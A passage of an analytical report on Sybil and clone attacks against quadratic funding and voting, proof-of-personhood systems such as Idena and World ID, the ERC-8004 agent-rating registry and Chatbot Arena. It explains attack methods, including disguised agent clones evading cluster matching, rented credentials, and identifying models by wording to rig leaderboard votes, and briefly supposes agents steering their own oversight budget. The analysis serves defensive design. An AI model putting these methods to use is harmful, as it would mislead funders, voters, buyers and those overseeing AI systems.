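These suspected cases are unproven, and their number depends on how strictly the software flags accounts. *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 12* (Bernardineli, 2021) estimated that Sybil accounts were 2.6 times as common in round 12 as in round 11, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 5.1.

People may have opened many of the accounts to get free tokens rather than matching money. Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief* attributes a large portion to "airdrop farming", in which people open many accounts in the hope that a project will later give tokens to its early supporters. These accounts still distort the match. Gitcoin estimated that squelching kept $879,000 from going to the wrong projects in round 14 and $285,000 in round 15. In round 15 it also found a ring of 33 projects that stood to receive about $250,000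 in matching.

Penalizing projects that benefit from Sybil donations can hurt innocent ones. Gitcoin's *Fileverse Grant Deactivation* describes a real software project that a senior reviewer excluded partly because it kept receiving such donations. Reviewers had cleared the project in earlier rounds because some of the donors were farming for airdrops and the project had not solicited them. If fake donations can disqualify a project, an operator could send them to a rival to get it excluded.

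### Passport and separate histories

Gitcoin's first defence was Passport, a score that donors raised by collecting "stamps", such as a verified Twitter, GitHub or Facebook account. A higher score increased the match on their donations. Gitcoin's *Insights from GR15 Identity analysis* reports that about 20,000 people used Passport in round 15 and that 58% of the squelched accounts had one. Given the donor totals, this means Gitcoin squelched about 27% of the accounts with a Passport and 20% of those without. A Passport was no sign of honesty, probably because it was worth more to people who planned to collect matching money with many accounts.

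Many of the stamps also came from accounts with little activity. Almost every Passport had a Twitter account, but fewer than half of those accounts had more than ten tweets. Fewer than a tenth of the GitHub users had five or more repositories. Gitcoin notes that people can buy such accounts in bulk, but that honest users may not have known they should collect more than the minimum.

Requiring more tweets and more code would have made fake accounts harder to create in 2022, but agents can now write both for months at almost no cost. Stricter requirements would mainly hurt newcomers. Gitcoin found that newcomers look much like low-effort Sybils, while experienced users look like sophisticated attackers. Donors who staked Gitcoin's own token looked very honest, but they had staked it before anyone knew that this would raise their score. Gitcoin expected future attackers to buy the token for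 that purpose.

Combined scores from several detection programs separated known honest accounts from known fakes better than Passport did. The programs used signs such as shared internet addresses, nonsense usernames and near-identical lists of donations. An operator running copies of an agent can avoid all of these signs by renting separate addresses and having each copy choose a plausible name and support a different set of causes.

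### Matching formulas that discount similar donors

Gitcoin's later approach changes the match itself. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, describe a formula that rewards projects for support from different groups of donors. Its formal name is connection-oriented quadratic funding, and people at Gitcoin often call it cluster matching. To calculate the match for a project P, it works as follows:

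1. Each project in the round defines a group, which consists of everyone who donated to it. A donor's weight in a group is the share of their total giving that went to that project.
2. Take two groups, such as the donors to Q and the donors to R, and leave out anyone who belongs to both.
3. For the remaining donors to Q, multiply each one's gift to P by their weight in Q's group, and add up the results. Do the same for R.
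4. Multiply the two sums and take the square root.
5. Repeat for every pair of groups, in both orders, and add everything up. Then scale the matches of all projects to fit the pool.

Suppose Carla gives 50 dollars to P and 50 to Q, while Dev gives 50 to P and 50 to R. Each has a weight of one half in their second group, so both sums are 50 × ½ = 25. The square root of 25 × 25 is 25, and counting the pair in both orders gives P a match of 50. Ordinary quadratic funding would give a match of 100. If Dev had chosen Q instead of R, P's match would be zero because nobody would be left on the other side of any pair. P's own group never adds to the match, because all of P's donors belong to it.

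The next table applies both formulas to 100 accounts with a dollar each, in a round with 100 other projects. The matches are in dollars before scaling, and nobody else donates to P.

| How each account spends its dollar | Quadratic match for P | Cluster match for P |
|---|---|---|
| All on P | 9,900 | 0 |
| Half on P, half on Q | 4,950 | 0 |
| Half on P, half on a different project for each account | 4,950 | 2,475 |
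| 99 cents on P, one cent on a different project for each account | 9,801 | 98 |

Cluster matching completely defeats simple clones that all support one project. Disguised copies do much better, but they have to give real money to other projects, because donating only a cent earns them very little. An earlier version of the formula lacked this protection because it grouped donors by the exact list of projects they supported, regardless of amount. Clones could each give a little to a different combination of projects and land in separate groups. Miller and colleagues discarded that version because the attack was about as severe as under ordinary quadratic funding.

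The current formula, at least as published, has its own weakness. The match depends mostly on how many other projects the operator's accounts support between them, so an operator can get a large match with a few accounts that make many small donations. Two accounts could each give 25 dollars to P and 50 cents to each of 50 other projects, with no overlap between the two sets of 50. They would spend the same 100 dollars and earn P a cluster match of 1,250, compared with a quadratic match of 50. The actual payout would depend on everyone else's donations, because the pool is fixed. Miller and colleagues describe the formula as reducing only some basic attacks, and stopping fraud was not their main aim in designing it.

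The second row of the table could also describe 100 real neighbours who each support their library and their school. If they are the library's only donors, it gets no match, while the disguised clones in the third row get 2,475 dollars. One of the eight volunteer round managers Miller and colleagues interviewed complained about this effect, saying that donors who had watched projects deliver over several rounds, and had separately reached the same conclusion, "start getting penalized".

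The clone-robust weights for news feeds have the same drawback, but it is more serious for matching funds. If 100 forecasters all rely on one source, counting them as one loses little information. But donations also show how many people want something, and 100 people who want a library are still 100 people if they all want a school too. Likewise, if 100 donors asked the same AI assistant how to divide ten dollars and all followed its advice, their donations would earn no matching funds for their projects.

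An even earlier design shows how hard it is to set the right discount. It guaranteed that a group's match would grow only with the square root of what its members gave, by taking an extra square root of a donation whenever the donor had a connection to the other group. At Gitcoin, the groups overlapped so much that almost every donation was discounted this way, and all projects ended up with similar amounts. Staff and applicants worried that good projects no longer stood out.

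All eight round managers nevertheless thought that the current formula distributed money better than ordinary quadratic funding, which six of them criticised for favouring the most popular projects. Half worried that it gave people less reason to take part. Eight interviews are weak evidence, and one of the paper's authors worked part-time at Gitcoin during some of the research. But managers could choose their formula, and 32 of the 38 rounds that Gitcoin hosted between late 2023 and 2025 used cluster matching or a mixture of cluster matching and ordinary quadratic funding. Those 32 rounds distributed about four million dollars.

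### Agents and quadratic voting in 2026

Gitcoin's fraud figures date from before operators could hand the work to capable AI agents, so they are a poor guide to how many fake donors a round would attract in 2026. Research from 2026 deals mostly with quadratic voting, which is closely related to quadratic funding and in which casting v votes costs v² credits. *Toward Web 4.0* discusses it for decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, whose members use digital tokens to vote on shared funds and software. It argues that the method's known weakness to Sybil attacks becomes acute when agents can open accounts cheaply, but gives no count of agents caught voting.

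In *Concave is the New Linear*, Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026) calculated what such an attack would cost. Most DAOs give each token one vote, which lets a few rich holders decide. Under quadratic voting, a wallet with w tokens gets √w votes, so a holder with 10,000 tokens gets 100 votes instead of 10,000. But anyone can open more wallets, and splitting the tokens evenly over n of them multiplies the votes by √n.

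Some designers hoped that transaction fees would make splitting too expensive. Bennett and colleagues proved that fees only slow it down. If each wallet costs c tokens to set up and use, an attacker with a budget of A tokens can get about

A / (2√c)

votes. Twice the budget buys twice the votes, just as under one vote per token, while an honest holder with a single wallet needs four times the tokens to double their votes. Making wallets 100 times as expensive reduces the attacker's votes only by a factor of ten.

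Bennett and colleagues calculated what it would have cost an attacker to match all the honest voters in the ten latest votes at each of five large DAOs. At Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, the attacker would have needed 303 million dollars on average with one vote per token, but only about 75,000 under quadratic voting with many wallets. The same 75,000 dollars in a single wallet would have bought less than half a percent of the votes needed. The quadratic voting figures are hypothetical, since the DAOs had not used that rule for those votes. They also assume that honest voters would not split their own tokens or turn out in larger numbers against a visible attack. But the attack is more than 4,000 times cheaper under quadratic voting with many wallets than with one vote per token, so the attacker could afford to match a lot of extra turnout.

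Bennett and colleagues suggest combining quadratic voting with a second test. One option requires a proposal to pass both a quadratic vote and an ordinary token vote, so someone using clones would still need the full amount of money to win the token vote. This also restores the richest holders' power to block proposals. The other option requires yes votes from a minimum number of people with verified identities.

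*Resourced Authority* (August 2026) proposes using quadratic funding to help govern AI agents, including to fund and divide a limited budget for overseeing them. It also depends on identity checks, because it leaves protection against Sybil attacks to a separate system. An operator whose agents could pass as separate contributors might steer oversight away from those agents.

Proof of personhood could supply the missing check, but Bennett and colleagues expect attackers to fake credentials or buy them from real people. In their view, it protects a vote only if getting enough credentials costs more than the attacker can gain. A 20-dollar credential could be adequate for a small grant round but wouldn't protect a treasury of hundreds of millions.

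## One person, one account: Idena and personhood credentials

Organisers of a quadratic vote or a matching fund need to know how many people are behind the accounts, and they couldn't learn this from Gitcoin's scores for linked social-media profiles. Proof-of-personhood systems address this problem by giving each person one account or credential, ideally without recording who that person is.

Designers have found several ways to check that a newcomer is a person and hasn't joined before. Some systems make everyone take a test at the same time, because nobody can take two at once. Others measure part of the body, such as the iris, and compare the result with earlier members' measurements. Vouching systems rely on existing members. In Proof of Humanity, an applicant submits a video and a deposit and needs a verified member to vouch for them. Members then have several days to challenge the application,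 and a successful challenger takes the deposit. An issuer can also rely on government identification, such as passports or tax numbers.

All of these have known weaknesses. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) notes that a central authority can shut people out, deepfakes can fool the members who vouch, and biometric data can leak. The study follows Idena, a blockchain network that used simultaneous tests. Nikulin founded Idena, and he and Berman hold its tokens, but the findings are unfavorable to it.

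### A test that everyone takes at once

Idena launched in August 2019 and aimed to give each person one vote and one reward. Every one to three weeks, all members logged in at the same hour and had two minutes to solve six picture puzzles. Each puzzle showed the same pictures in two orders, and the member had to choose the order that told a story.

Idena's test comes close to meeting Douceur's condition for limiting everyone to one identity, because people take it at the same time and have roughly equal amounts of attention. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate from anecdotes that a few unusually quick people could keep two accounts, and very rarely three. Up to May 2022, bots failed to create fake accounts. Today's models could probably solve such puzzles, and the time limit would not stop an operator who can run a thousand copies at once.

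Idena also made accounts hard to sell. It locked 20% of each account's rewards as a stake. Anyone with the account's private key, the secret code that controls it, could withdraw the stake, which ended the account's verified status. A seller could keep a copy of the key and empty the account after the sale, so buying one was risky. A buyer would also have needed someone to pass the next test.

### Renting people instead of buying accounts

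Operators got around the limit of one account per person by hiring people. During Idena's first 18 months, groups of accounts began sending their rewards to the same address at the same moment, which suggested that one program held all their keys. In December 2020, a Russian operator told the Idena team about finding more than 500 people who would take the tests, or recruit others, for payment in local currency. Some operators handed out altered software that hid the private key from the person taking the test.

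An account earned between $1.60 and $98 per testing period, with a median of $14, for 15 to 30 minutes of work. Ohlhaver and colleagues put the median income at $2.18 an hour in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia, where another large operator worked. An operator who paid someone the Russian median for half an hour would spend $1.09 of the $14 and could keep most of the remaining $12.91. Nobody knows what people received, because operators paid them outside the network. An Egyptian operator shared images of children taking the tests, and it is unclear whether the children were paid or thought it was a game.

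In March 2021, Idena tried to bring these pools into the open. It let accounts join a pool officially, without handing over their keys. The pool's operator received its members' spendable rewards and had one vote, however many members the pool had. The operator also needed only one node, a computer that helps run the network, instead of one per account. If *a* is the number of accounts, *c* and *m* are the rewards each account earns from tests and from running the network, *t* is the cost of a member's time and *n* the cost of a node, the pool's profit rose from

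a(c + m − t − n) to a(c + m − t) − n

If a node cost one dollar per period, a pool of 500 accounts sharing one node saved 499 dollars per period. Between June 2021 and May 2022, pools with more than 15 accounts grew from 22% to 61% of the network, while accounts outside any pool fell from 62% to 27%. The table shows the position in May 2022.

| | Share of accounts | Share of rewards | Share of votes |
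|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts outside any pool | 27% | 18% | 89% |
| All pools with more than 15 accounts | 61% | 70% | 2.4% |
| The 23 largest operators | at least 40% | 48% | – |
| The three largest operators | 19% | 24% | – |

To identify the largest operators, Ohlhaver and colleagues examined the 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts. All of them showed signs that somebody other than the members held the keys, such as many accounts joining or leaving at the same instant. Transfers between pools showed that some pools had the same owner, so the researchers counted 23 operators in total.

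Some members may have handed over their keys willingly, to save themselves trouble. Ohlhaver and colleagues think this was uncommon, because they found nobody advertising such a service and no members complaining about it. Two of the biggest operators, with about 14% of all accounts, confirmed that they paid people to take the tests. The members' consent makes no difference to an aggregator, because one operator decides what the accounts do either way.

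If Idena had put a question to every account in May 2022 and counted each answer once, three operators could have supplied 19% of the answers. That is more than the 17% of ballots that overturned a 60 to 40 majority in the opening example. A different person had solved the picture puzzles for nearly every one of the operators' accounts, but those people would not have considered the question, so the organisers could not have used the number of people to tell how many independent judgments they had received.

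### Why Idena changed its rewards

The operators quickly sold the tokens they earned, which pushed down the price for everyone else. The network also had fewer independent nodes, which made it easier to attack. By May 2022, members were openly discussing collapse, and Idena switched to rewards that increase less than proportionally with an account's stake.

Members outside the pools were a minority of accounts, but they could pass the change because each pool had only one vote. Operators could have gained votes by releasing their accounts from the pools and waiting three testing periods. None did, apparently because they valued the savings on nodes more than the extra votes.

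The new rule works against operators who cash out everything they can. Accounts in the 31 large pools had an average stake of about 134 tokens, compared with 383 in pools of fewer than 15 accounts, which were often groups of family or friends. To earn more, an operator would have to leave money in hundreds of accounts, where any member who learned the key could take it.

But an operator still earns more by spreading a stake over more people's accounts, just as splitting tokens over more wallets brings more votes under quadratic voting. The rule also abandons the aim of equal rewards, since richer members earn more. Two of the three largest networks closed after this and later rule changes. The token's price had also been falling, so the new rules may not be the only cause.

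### Personhood credentials

Idena members had to take a new test every few weeks, and the test served only one network. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a credential that people obtain once and can use on many websites to prove they are human without revealing anything else about themselves.

An issuer, such as a government agency, first checks that the applicant is a person and has not already received a credential from it. The check includes an offline step, such as attending an appointment or showing a physical document. The holder keeps the credential on a phone. When the holder opens an account on a website, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the phone holds a valid credential without revealing which one.

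The website must still be able to recognise someone who signs up twice, so the credential produces a fixed pseudonym for each website, for example by hashing the holder's secret key together with the website's name. A second attempt on the same website gives the same pseudonym, so the website can refuse it. The holder's pseudonym on another website is different, and nobody can link the two, even if both websites and the issuer compare their records.

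Adler and colleagues rely on the fact that AI in 2024 could not pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography. If AI gained either ability, an operator could make credentials that have no person behind them.

Each issuer gives a person only one credential. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single body controls who counts as a person. But if a website accepts credentials from five issuers and treats them all alike, one person can open five accounts. Adler and colleagues also want credentials to expire, or holders to prove themselves again periodically, which discourages theft and sale. Idena required this proof every few weeks, and the operators hired people to provide it.

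### World ID in 2026

The largest such system is World ID, from Tools for Humanity, a company that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. A metal sphere called an Orb photographs a person's face and irises and checks that they have not registered before. The project launched in 2023 as Worldcoin and gave cryptocurrency to people who agreed to a scan.

By July 2026, Orbs had verified more than 18 million people, about 0.2% of the world's population, according to Eightco (2026), an investor in the project. Another 21 million had joined without an Orb check. North America had roughly 1.1 million users, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). In 2021, the company's target was a billion people by 2023, according to Protos' *World Network is still 988 million sign-ups short* (2025). Growth seems to have slowed. World was adding about 700,000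 people a month in the period up to March 2025, but its total went from nearly 18 million in March 2026, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* (2026), to just the "more than 18 million" reported in July.

So few people hold a World ID that a forecasting site or shop that required one would turn away almost everyone. If it made the credential optional and counted all accounts equally, clones could join without one.

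World is now trying to sell the system to employers and banks. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) describes a version for Zoom that became generally available to business customers in October. This version compares the Orb's photograph of a participant with a live selfie and the video from the call, and shows a "Human" badge beside the participant if all three match. The badge stays on the account for 24 hours after a check, or up to 30 days if the employer chooses. World also announced tools for banks but named no bank as a customer. The World ID app is available in more than 150 countries, but full proof of being human still requires a visit to an Orb (EconoTimes, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*, 2026).

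People have also sold World credentials. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite 2023 reports that sellers on Chinese websites offered credentials from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya, and an allegation that they were at one point priced at $30 each. At that price, credentials for the 21 clones that overturned the 60 to 40 vote would cost $630. In the Gitcoin example, the operator of 100 fake donors received about $9,090 in matching funds. Credentials for those donors would cost $3,000, so the operator would still make about $6,000.

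The $30 figure is an old allegation, and World has since introduced the selfie check, which makes a credential harder to use after it is sold. But a hired person can take a selfie whenever the operator asks. Idena's operators could afford local wages even though each account earned only $2 per period. At $2 each, the 100 fake donors would cost $200. World may be harder to abuse than Idena, because the operator has to find people near an Orb and call on them at the right moment. The comparison still suggests that $30 is not a safe lower limit.

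World's token rewards gave people a reason to buy accounts. The project began winding them down in July 2026, according to The Defiant's *World Enters 'Phase 3,' Extends Proof of Human to AI Agents*, and now wants businesses to pay for verification. Ending the rewards removes one motive for collecting credentials, but it doesn't deter an operator who wants to use them to get votes or matching money elsewhere.

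### Agents that carry their owner's credential

A person with one credential can let an AI agent use the account, so a proof of personhood doesn't show that a person wrote a particular post or forecast. In March, World launched AgentKit, a product that lets a verified person delegate their World ID to agents (Snow 2026, *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*). A later version works with common coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, according to Unchained's *World Expands AgentKit as It Bids to Verify the Humans*.

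AgentKit lets websites set limits for each person instead of each agent. In an example from Emelia's *World AgentKit Explained*, a website offers three free uses, and someone with 100 agents still gets only three in total because all 100 are linked to the same human. Organisers of pooled forecasts could use the same method, for instance to add together each person's stakes in a WALLA contest before applying the charge.

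Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, built a prototype that ties an agent more closely to its owner. The agent stores its owner's biometric data and starts only for that owner. A public blockchain records which agents belong to which verified user. Each agent also proves cryptographically that its program matches the digital fingerprint of the one its owner registered. Two agents with the same fingerprint must be running the same program, but changing a single line produces a new fingerprint, so different fingerprints are not evidence that two agents are independent. The record of owners is more useful for finding clones.

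*Position* (South, 2025) argues that agents need this sort of authenticated delegation and that developers should build it on existing web standards. Little of this is settled yet; *Toward Web 4.0* counted 13 proposed standards for AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain, of which only two were final. Linking agents to companies instead of people would set a weaker limit, because one person can register several companies.

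### What a credential does about clones

If an operator has only one credential, a limit of one account per person works equally well against exact, disguised and coordinated copies. The website doesn't have to compare the agents' wording or guess whether they are coordinating. The operator can still run a thousand agents, but together they get one vote or one payment.

An operator can get around the limit of one account per person by renting other people's credentials. With credentials from a thousand people, the operator can run a thousand clones that all pass the check. The personhood requirement then puts a price on each account, like the cost of an extra vote in Wagman and Conitzer's rule.

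Cryptographers have proposed a partial remedy for vote-buying that requires voters to prove they have full use of their own key. A voter who can always vote freely can't sell an enforceable promise to vote a certain way. Ohlhaver and colleagues point out that this proves only that somebody has full use of the key, and on Idena that person was often the operator.

Credentials have no effect on honest copies. In the opening example, the 21 people whose assistants all reported 0.9 could each hold a valid credential, so a website would count 21 forecasts. That count would be right for an election, but a forecasting site would still have to estimate how much the forecasts overlap.

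### Privacy and exclusion

Several governments have objected to the way World collected its data. Torpey reports that a Kenyan court ordered it in May 2025 to delete biometric data because it had used tokens to induce consent. The Philippine privacy regulator stopped it for a similar reason that October. Hong Kong's regulator had ordered it to stop scanning in 2024, calling the collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive".

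World replies that people don't have to trust it with the Orb's photographs, because it leaves them on the user's own phone and publishes its code. Ending the token payments may answer the complaints about consent better. *The Orb's Eye*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, describes risks that neither step removes, including authoritarian governments tracking people across borders and attackers obtaining World IDs from users who don't realise it. People also can't change their irises as they would a leaked password.

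Adler and colleagues argue that a credential needn't use biometrics. They also worry that without one, websites overwhelmed by AI accounts may demand full identity documents and connect everything people do online to their legal names. A credential that reveals only that its holder is human would be much less intrusive. This argument is strong for websites that would otherwise ask for a passport, but weaker for those that now require no identification.

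Any requirement also excludes some people, such as those who live far from an Orb or have no suitable documents. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* reports World's claim that over half of the world's population lacks identification that a computer can verify. World uses the figure to argue for eye scans, so it has an interest in a high number, but any system based on documents does face this problem. To reduce this exclusion, Adler and colleagues suggest letting people choose among issuers that use different kinds of proof. That would include more people and make them less dependent on one issuer, but it would also let an operator collect several credentials from each person hired.

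Privacy also makes rented people harder to find. Ohlhaver and colleagues could trace Idena's operators because the network published every transfer between accounts. By design, Adler and colleagues' credentials prevent websites from linking a person's accounts. If an operator used the same 500 rented people on ten websites, each website would have 500 seemingly unrelated accounts, and the websites could not use the credentials to discover that the same people were on all ten.

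## Ratings of AI agents and models: ERC-8004 and Chatbot Arena

People who hire an AI agent usually care more about whether it does good work than about who owns it. Online shops help buyers judge quality with ratings, and similar systems now exist for agents and the models they run on. Operators can use clones both as raters, by opening accounts that praise their own agent, and as entrants, by submitting several copies of one model in the hope that one gets a lucky score.

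### ERC-8004

ERC-8004 is a public standard for registering AI agents on a blockchain. It launched on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. Each agent gets an identity, and other accounts can leave feedback about it as a number and two optional labels, such as "quality". The standard is meant to let agents from different companies look up each other's records before they trade. Reviewers don't have to show that they have used the agent. The software blocks ratings only from the agent's owner and authorised operators, who can get around this by opening another account.

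Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected all the ERC-8004 records on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base blockchains up to 13 May 2026. More than 170,000 agents had registered, but most were placeholders. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had a valid description file that listed at least one service.

The plain average of an agent's feedback is very easy to manipulate, because the standard sets almost no limit on the numbers. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single extra rating of

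(n + 1)τ − nm

moves the average to any target τ (tau). The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, so one rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero. The median cost of submitting a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base.

Using the median and limiting ratings to a range of 0 to 100 would stop this trick, but it would not stop clones. The average rated agent on Base had about four ratings. If all four were honest, five clones could set the median rating at a total cost of just over a cent. That is far less than the 70 cents the median Base agent had received, among those with payments that Xiong and colleagues could trace.

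### Tracing reviewers to a common funder

A new blockchain account needs a little money to pay transaction fees, and the public ledger records where that money came from. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's first funding to its source and flagged reviewers who shared a source as probable Sybils.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
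| Accounts that wrote them | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Records without evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Flagged share of the records without evidence | 40.6% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing all flagged records | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Accounts with the same funder may have different operators. For example, two strangers may buy their first coins from the same exchange, so the method depends on excluding such sources. But the behaviour of some groups is hard to explain without a common operator. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts, each of which gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the accounts then made no more transactions. On BSC, a group of 20 accounts wrote 21,863 records, about three quarters of all the feedback there.

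Among agents that also had other feedback, removing the flagged records raised scores by a median of 9 points on BSC and lowered them by a median of 11 on Ethereum. The BSC group's most common score was 70. Some of the flagged accounts may belong to automated rating services, not to people promoting their own agents. This matters for judging the operator's motives, but 20 ratings from one such service still give a buyer only one opinion.

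The method would also miss an operator who funds each account from a different source. It would miss honest copies too, since strangers whose agents run on the same model normally have separate funds.

### Why payment claims didn't help

Reviewers can attach a file with evidence that they paid for the agent's work, but ignoring feedback without such a file would probably not help buyers avoid fake reviews. On Base, Xiong and colleagues flagged 92.6% of the 770 records that claimed a payment, the same share as among records with no evidence. On Ethereum, they flagged both records that claimed a payment and all 38 that named a task.

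One reason is that the registry never checks the file, so a reviewer can enter any payment code. Still, 669 records on Base contained a code that matched a real transaction. In 668 of them, the money went to a single escrow account, which holds payments for many agents until they finish their work. The ledger doesn't show which agent a deposit was for, so the codes prove that somebody paid, but not that the reviewer paid the agent they rated.

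Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry require a verifiable payment or task for each rating and limit the combined influence of accounts that share a funder. Checking payments would make empty reviews more expensive, but an operator's clones can hire the operator's own agent. The money then returns to the operator, minus fees, as in wash trading on a prediction market. A review backed by a 100-dollar payment might therefore cost only a few dollars to fake. If organisers want to weight reviews by money, the fees that reviewers can't recover are a better measure than the payments.

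### Trust from a chosen starting point

The ERC-8004 specification warns that plain averages attract Sybils, and its averaging function requires the buyer to supply a list of reviewers to include. There is also a theoretical reason for asking buyers to choose. Cheng and Friedman's proof, introduced in the first section, shows that no reputation score can be sybilproof if it is symmetric, meaning that it depends only on who recommends whom and treats all accounts alike.

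For example, suppose Ana recommends Ben and Cleo, and Ben recommends Cleo and, a little, Mal. Cleo has the best score and Mal the worst. Mal then opens four new accounts, a fake Ana, Ben, Cleo and Mal, which recommend each other exactly as the real ones do. The fake Cleo is in the same position as the real Cleo, so any symmetric rule has to give them the same score. Mal now controls an account tied for first place without any new recommendation from a real person. According to Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, the impossibility also covers scores in the style of PageRank. PageRank, Google's original method, ranks a page highly if highly ranked pages link to it.

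An asymmetric rule can avoid this by starting from an account the organisers already trust. Suppose they have checked Ana, and the strength of each recommendation limits how much trust can pass along it.

| Recommendation | Strength |
|---|---|
| Ana to Ben | 10 |
| Ana to Cleo | 10 |
| Ben to Cleo | 5 |
| Ben to Mal | 3 |

An account's score is the most trust that can flow to it from Ana. Ben gets 10. Cleo gets 15, of which 10 comes directly and 5 through Ben. Mal gets 3. If Mal adds 100 clones that recommend each other with a strength of a million, none of them can score more than 3, because all the trust that reaches them has to pass through Ben's recommendation of Mal. The fake Cleo from the earlier attack gets nothing, because no trust reaches the copied accounts.

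This rule is sybilproof only in the sense that no clone can score higher than Mal could alone. If a website weights each account's vote by its score, the 100 clones have up to 300 votes in total, compared with Mal's original 3. To prevent this, the organisers would have to divide the 3 units among all the accounts that depend on Ben's recommendation.

Someone also has to choose the starting point. A skilled agent with no connection to Ana scores zero, and a mistake about Ana affects everyone. In ERC-8004, each buyer makes this choice. Xiong and colleagues found that the services expected to rate the reviewers had not yet emerged.

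### The cost of a fresh start

An operator can also use new accounts to escape a bad reputation. Suppose a job pays 40 dollars and an honest agent spends 30 dollars on computing to do it, for a profit of 10. An agent that takes the money and delivers nothing keeps all 40. It gets a bad rating, but its operator can register it again under a new name for a few cents. If buyers treat newcomers like agents with a good record, cheating earns about four times as much as honest work.

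Buyers can prevent this by making a new name expensive. If every newcomer has to do one unpaid job first, a cheat spends 30 dollars to gain 40. That is a profit of 10 dollars over two jobs, while an established honest agent would earn 20. But honest newcomers have to do the unpaid job too. Friedman and Resnick identified this cost when they showed that people have to distrust newcomers when names are cheap. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* summarises their remedy, which is to keep names free but use standard cryptography to make them impossible to replace. Personhood credentials work similarly when they give each holder one fixed pseudonym per website.

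Waiting periods are a weaker remedy than unpaid work, because an operator can register a thousand clones and let them all wait at once. An operator can also buy a good record, because an agent's identity under ERC-8004 is a token that its owner can sell, and the feedback stays attached to the token.

### When clones earn their links

SybilGuard and SybilRank apply the idea of a trusted starting point to whole social networks. Both rely on fake accounts having few links to honest ones. SybilRank first assigns trust to some accounts known to be honest, and in each round every account divides its trust equally among its neighbours. The process stops after a few rounds, before much trust reaches the fake accounts. SybilRank then ranks the accounts with the least trust per link as the most suspicious.

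If 1,000 honest accounts and 1,000 clones each have 20 links within their own group, and only five links connect the two groups, about 0.025% of the honest accounts' trust crosses to the clones in each round. After ten rounds, the clones have about 0.25% of the trust, although they are half of the network. Adding more clones wouldn't help their operator, because the five links limit how much trust reaches them.

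If each clone gets five links from honest accounts, for a total of 5,000, a fifth of the trust crosses between the two groups in each round. After ten rounds the clones have almost exactly half of it, so SybilRank can no longer distinguish them from the honest accounts.

Making 5,000 real contacts was a lot of work for people who ran fake accounts by hand. Cloned agents can make them by doing useful things, such as fixing software bugs or answering questions well. The people they help have good reason to recommend them, so a detector would find nothing false in the recommendations. The operator can later use the clones' standing to promote a worthless product. This attack is inferred from how SybilRank works and has not been tested.

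Xia and Wang tested a related weakness. They studied a system that chooses an agent for each task by its record in the relevant skill. If an agent has little or no record in that skill, the system borrows evidence from related skills and gives it a smaller weight β (beta). Suppose an agent has done one job in an easy skill, perfectly, and none in the target skill. Its estimated ability in the target skill is

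(β × 1 job × 1.0) / (β × 1 job) = 1.0

The weight cancels out, so even a very small β gives the agent a perfect score. An honest agent with 90 successes in 100 relevant jobs scores about 0.9, so it loses the work.

In one of Xia and Wang's tests, such an attacker raised the system's shortfall from 0 to 0.94. The shortfall is the average gap between the chosen agent's true ability and the best available agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Limiting β or the number of jobs per day didn't help. Refusing to borrow evidence for agents with no record in the target skill limited the damage, but an attacker can get around that rule by paying for some relevant jobs.

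An earlier paper, *Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025), is more optimistic about ranking agents. It proposes AgentRank-UC, which extends PageRank to two networks, one showing how often agents hire each other and the other how well the work went. The hiring agents report the totals, and the marketplace audits between 1% and 5% of the relationships. In the paper's simulation, which included cheating agents, the ranking resisted Sybil-style manipulation and did better than rankings based on usage or competence alone.

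That result comes from simulated agents, so it depends on how the researchers programmed the cheats. Better cheats look able to exploit parts of the design. Hired agents may confirm how many jobs they received, but if one operator controls both the hiring and the hired agents, the clones will confirm each other's reports. Newcomers also start with some rank so that buyers can find them, so an operator with 100 clones gets 100 starting shares. The design tries to limit this by giving unverified and new accounts less influence, so much of its protection again depends on identity checks.

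### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by asking the public to compare them. A user types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The website then reveals the models' names. It combines the votes using the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model a score R and assumes that A beats B with probability

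e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

The website calculates the scores that best fit all the votes, so a vote can raise a model's score even if the model isn't part of it. If model A has often beaten model B, and B then beats model C, A's earlier wins over B become stronger evidence that A is good.

Companies and investors pay attention to the ranking, which gives model makers a reason to manipulate it. Hiding the models' names is meant to stop people from voting for a favourite, but models have recognisable habits of wording. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) showed that a simple program could identify a given model's answers with more than 95% accuracy. The paper then used about 1.7 million past votes to simulate an attacker who votes whenever the target model appears.

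| Change in the target's rank | Dishonest votes | Conversations needed to cast them |
|---|---|---|
| First to second | 557 | 35,000 |
| Fifth to fourth | 322 | 18,000 |
| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

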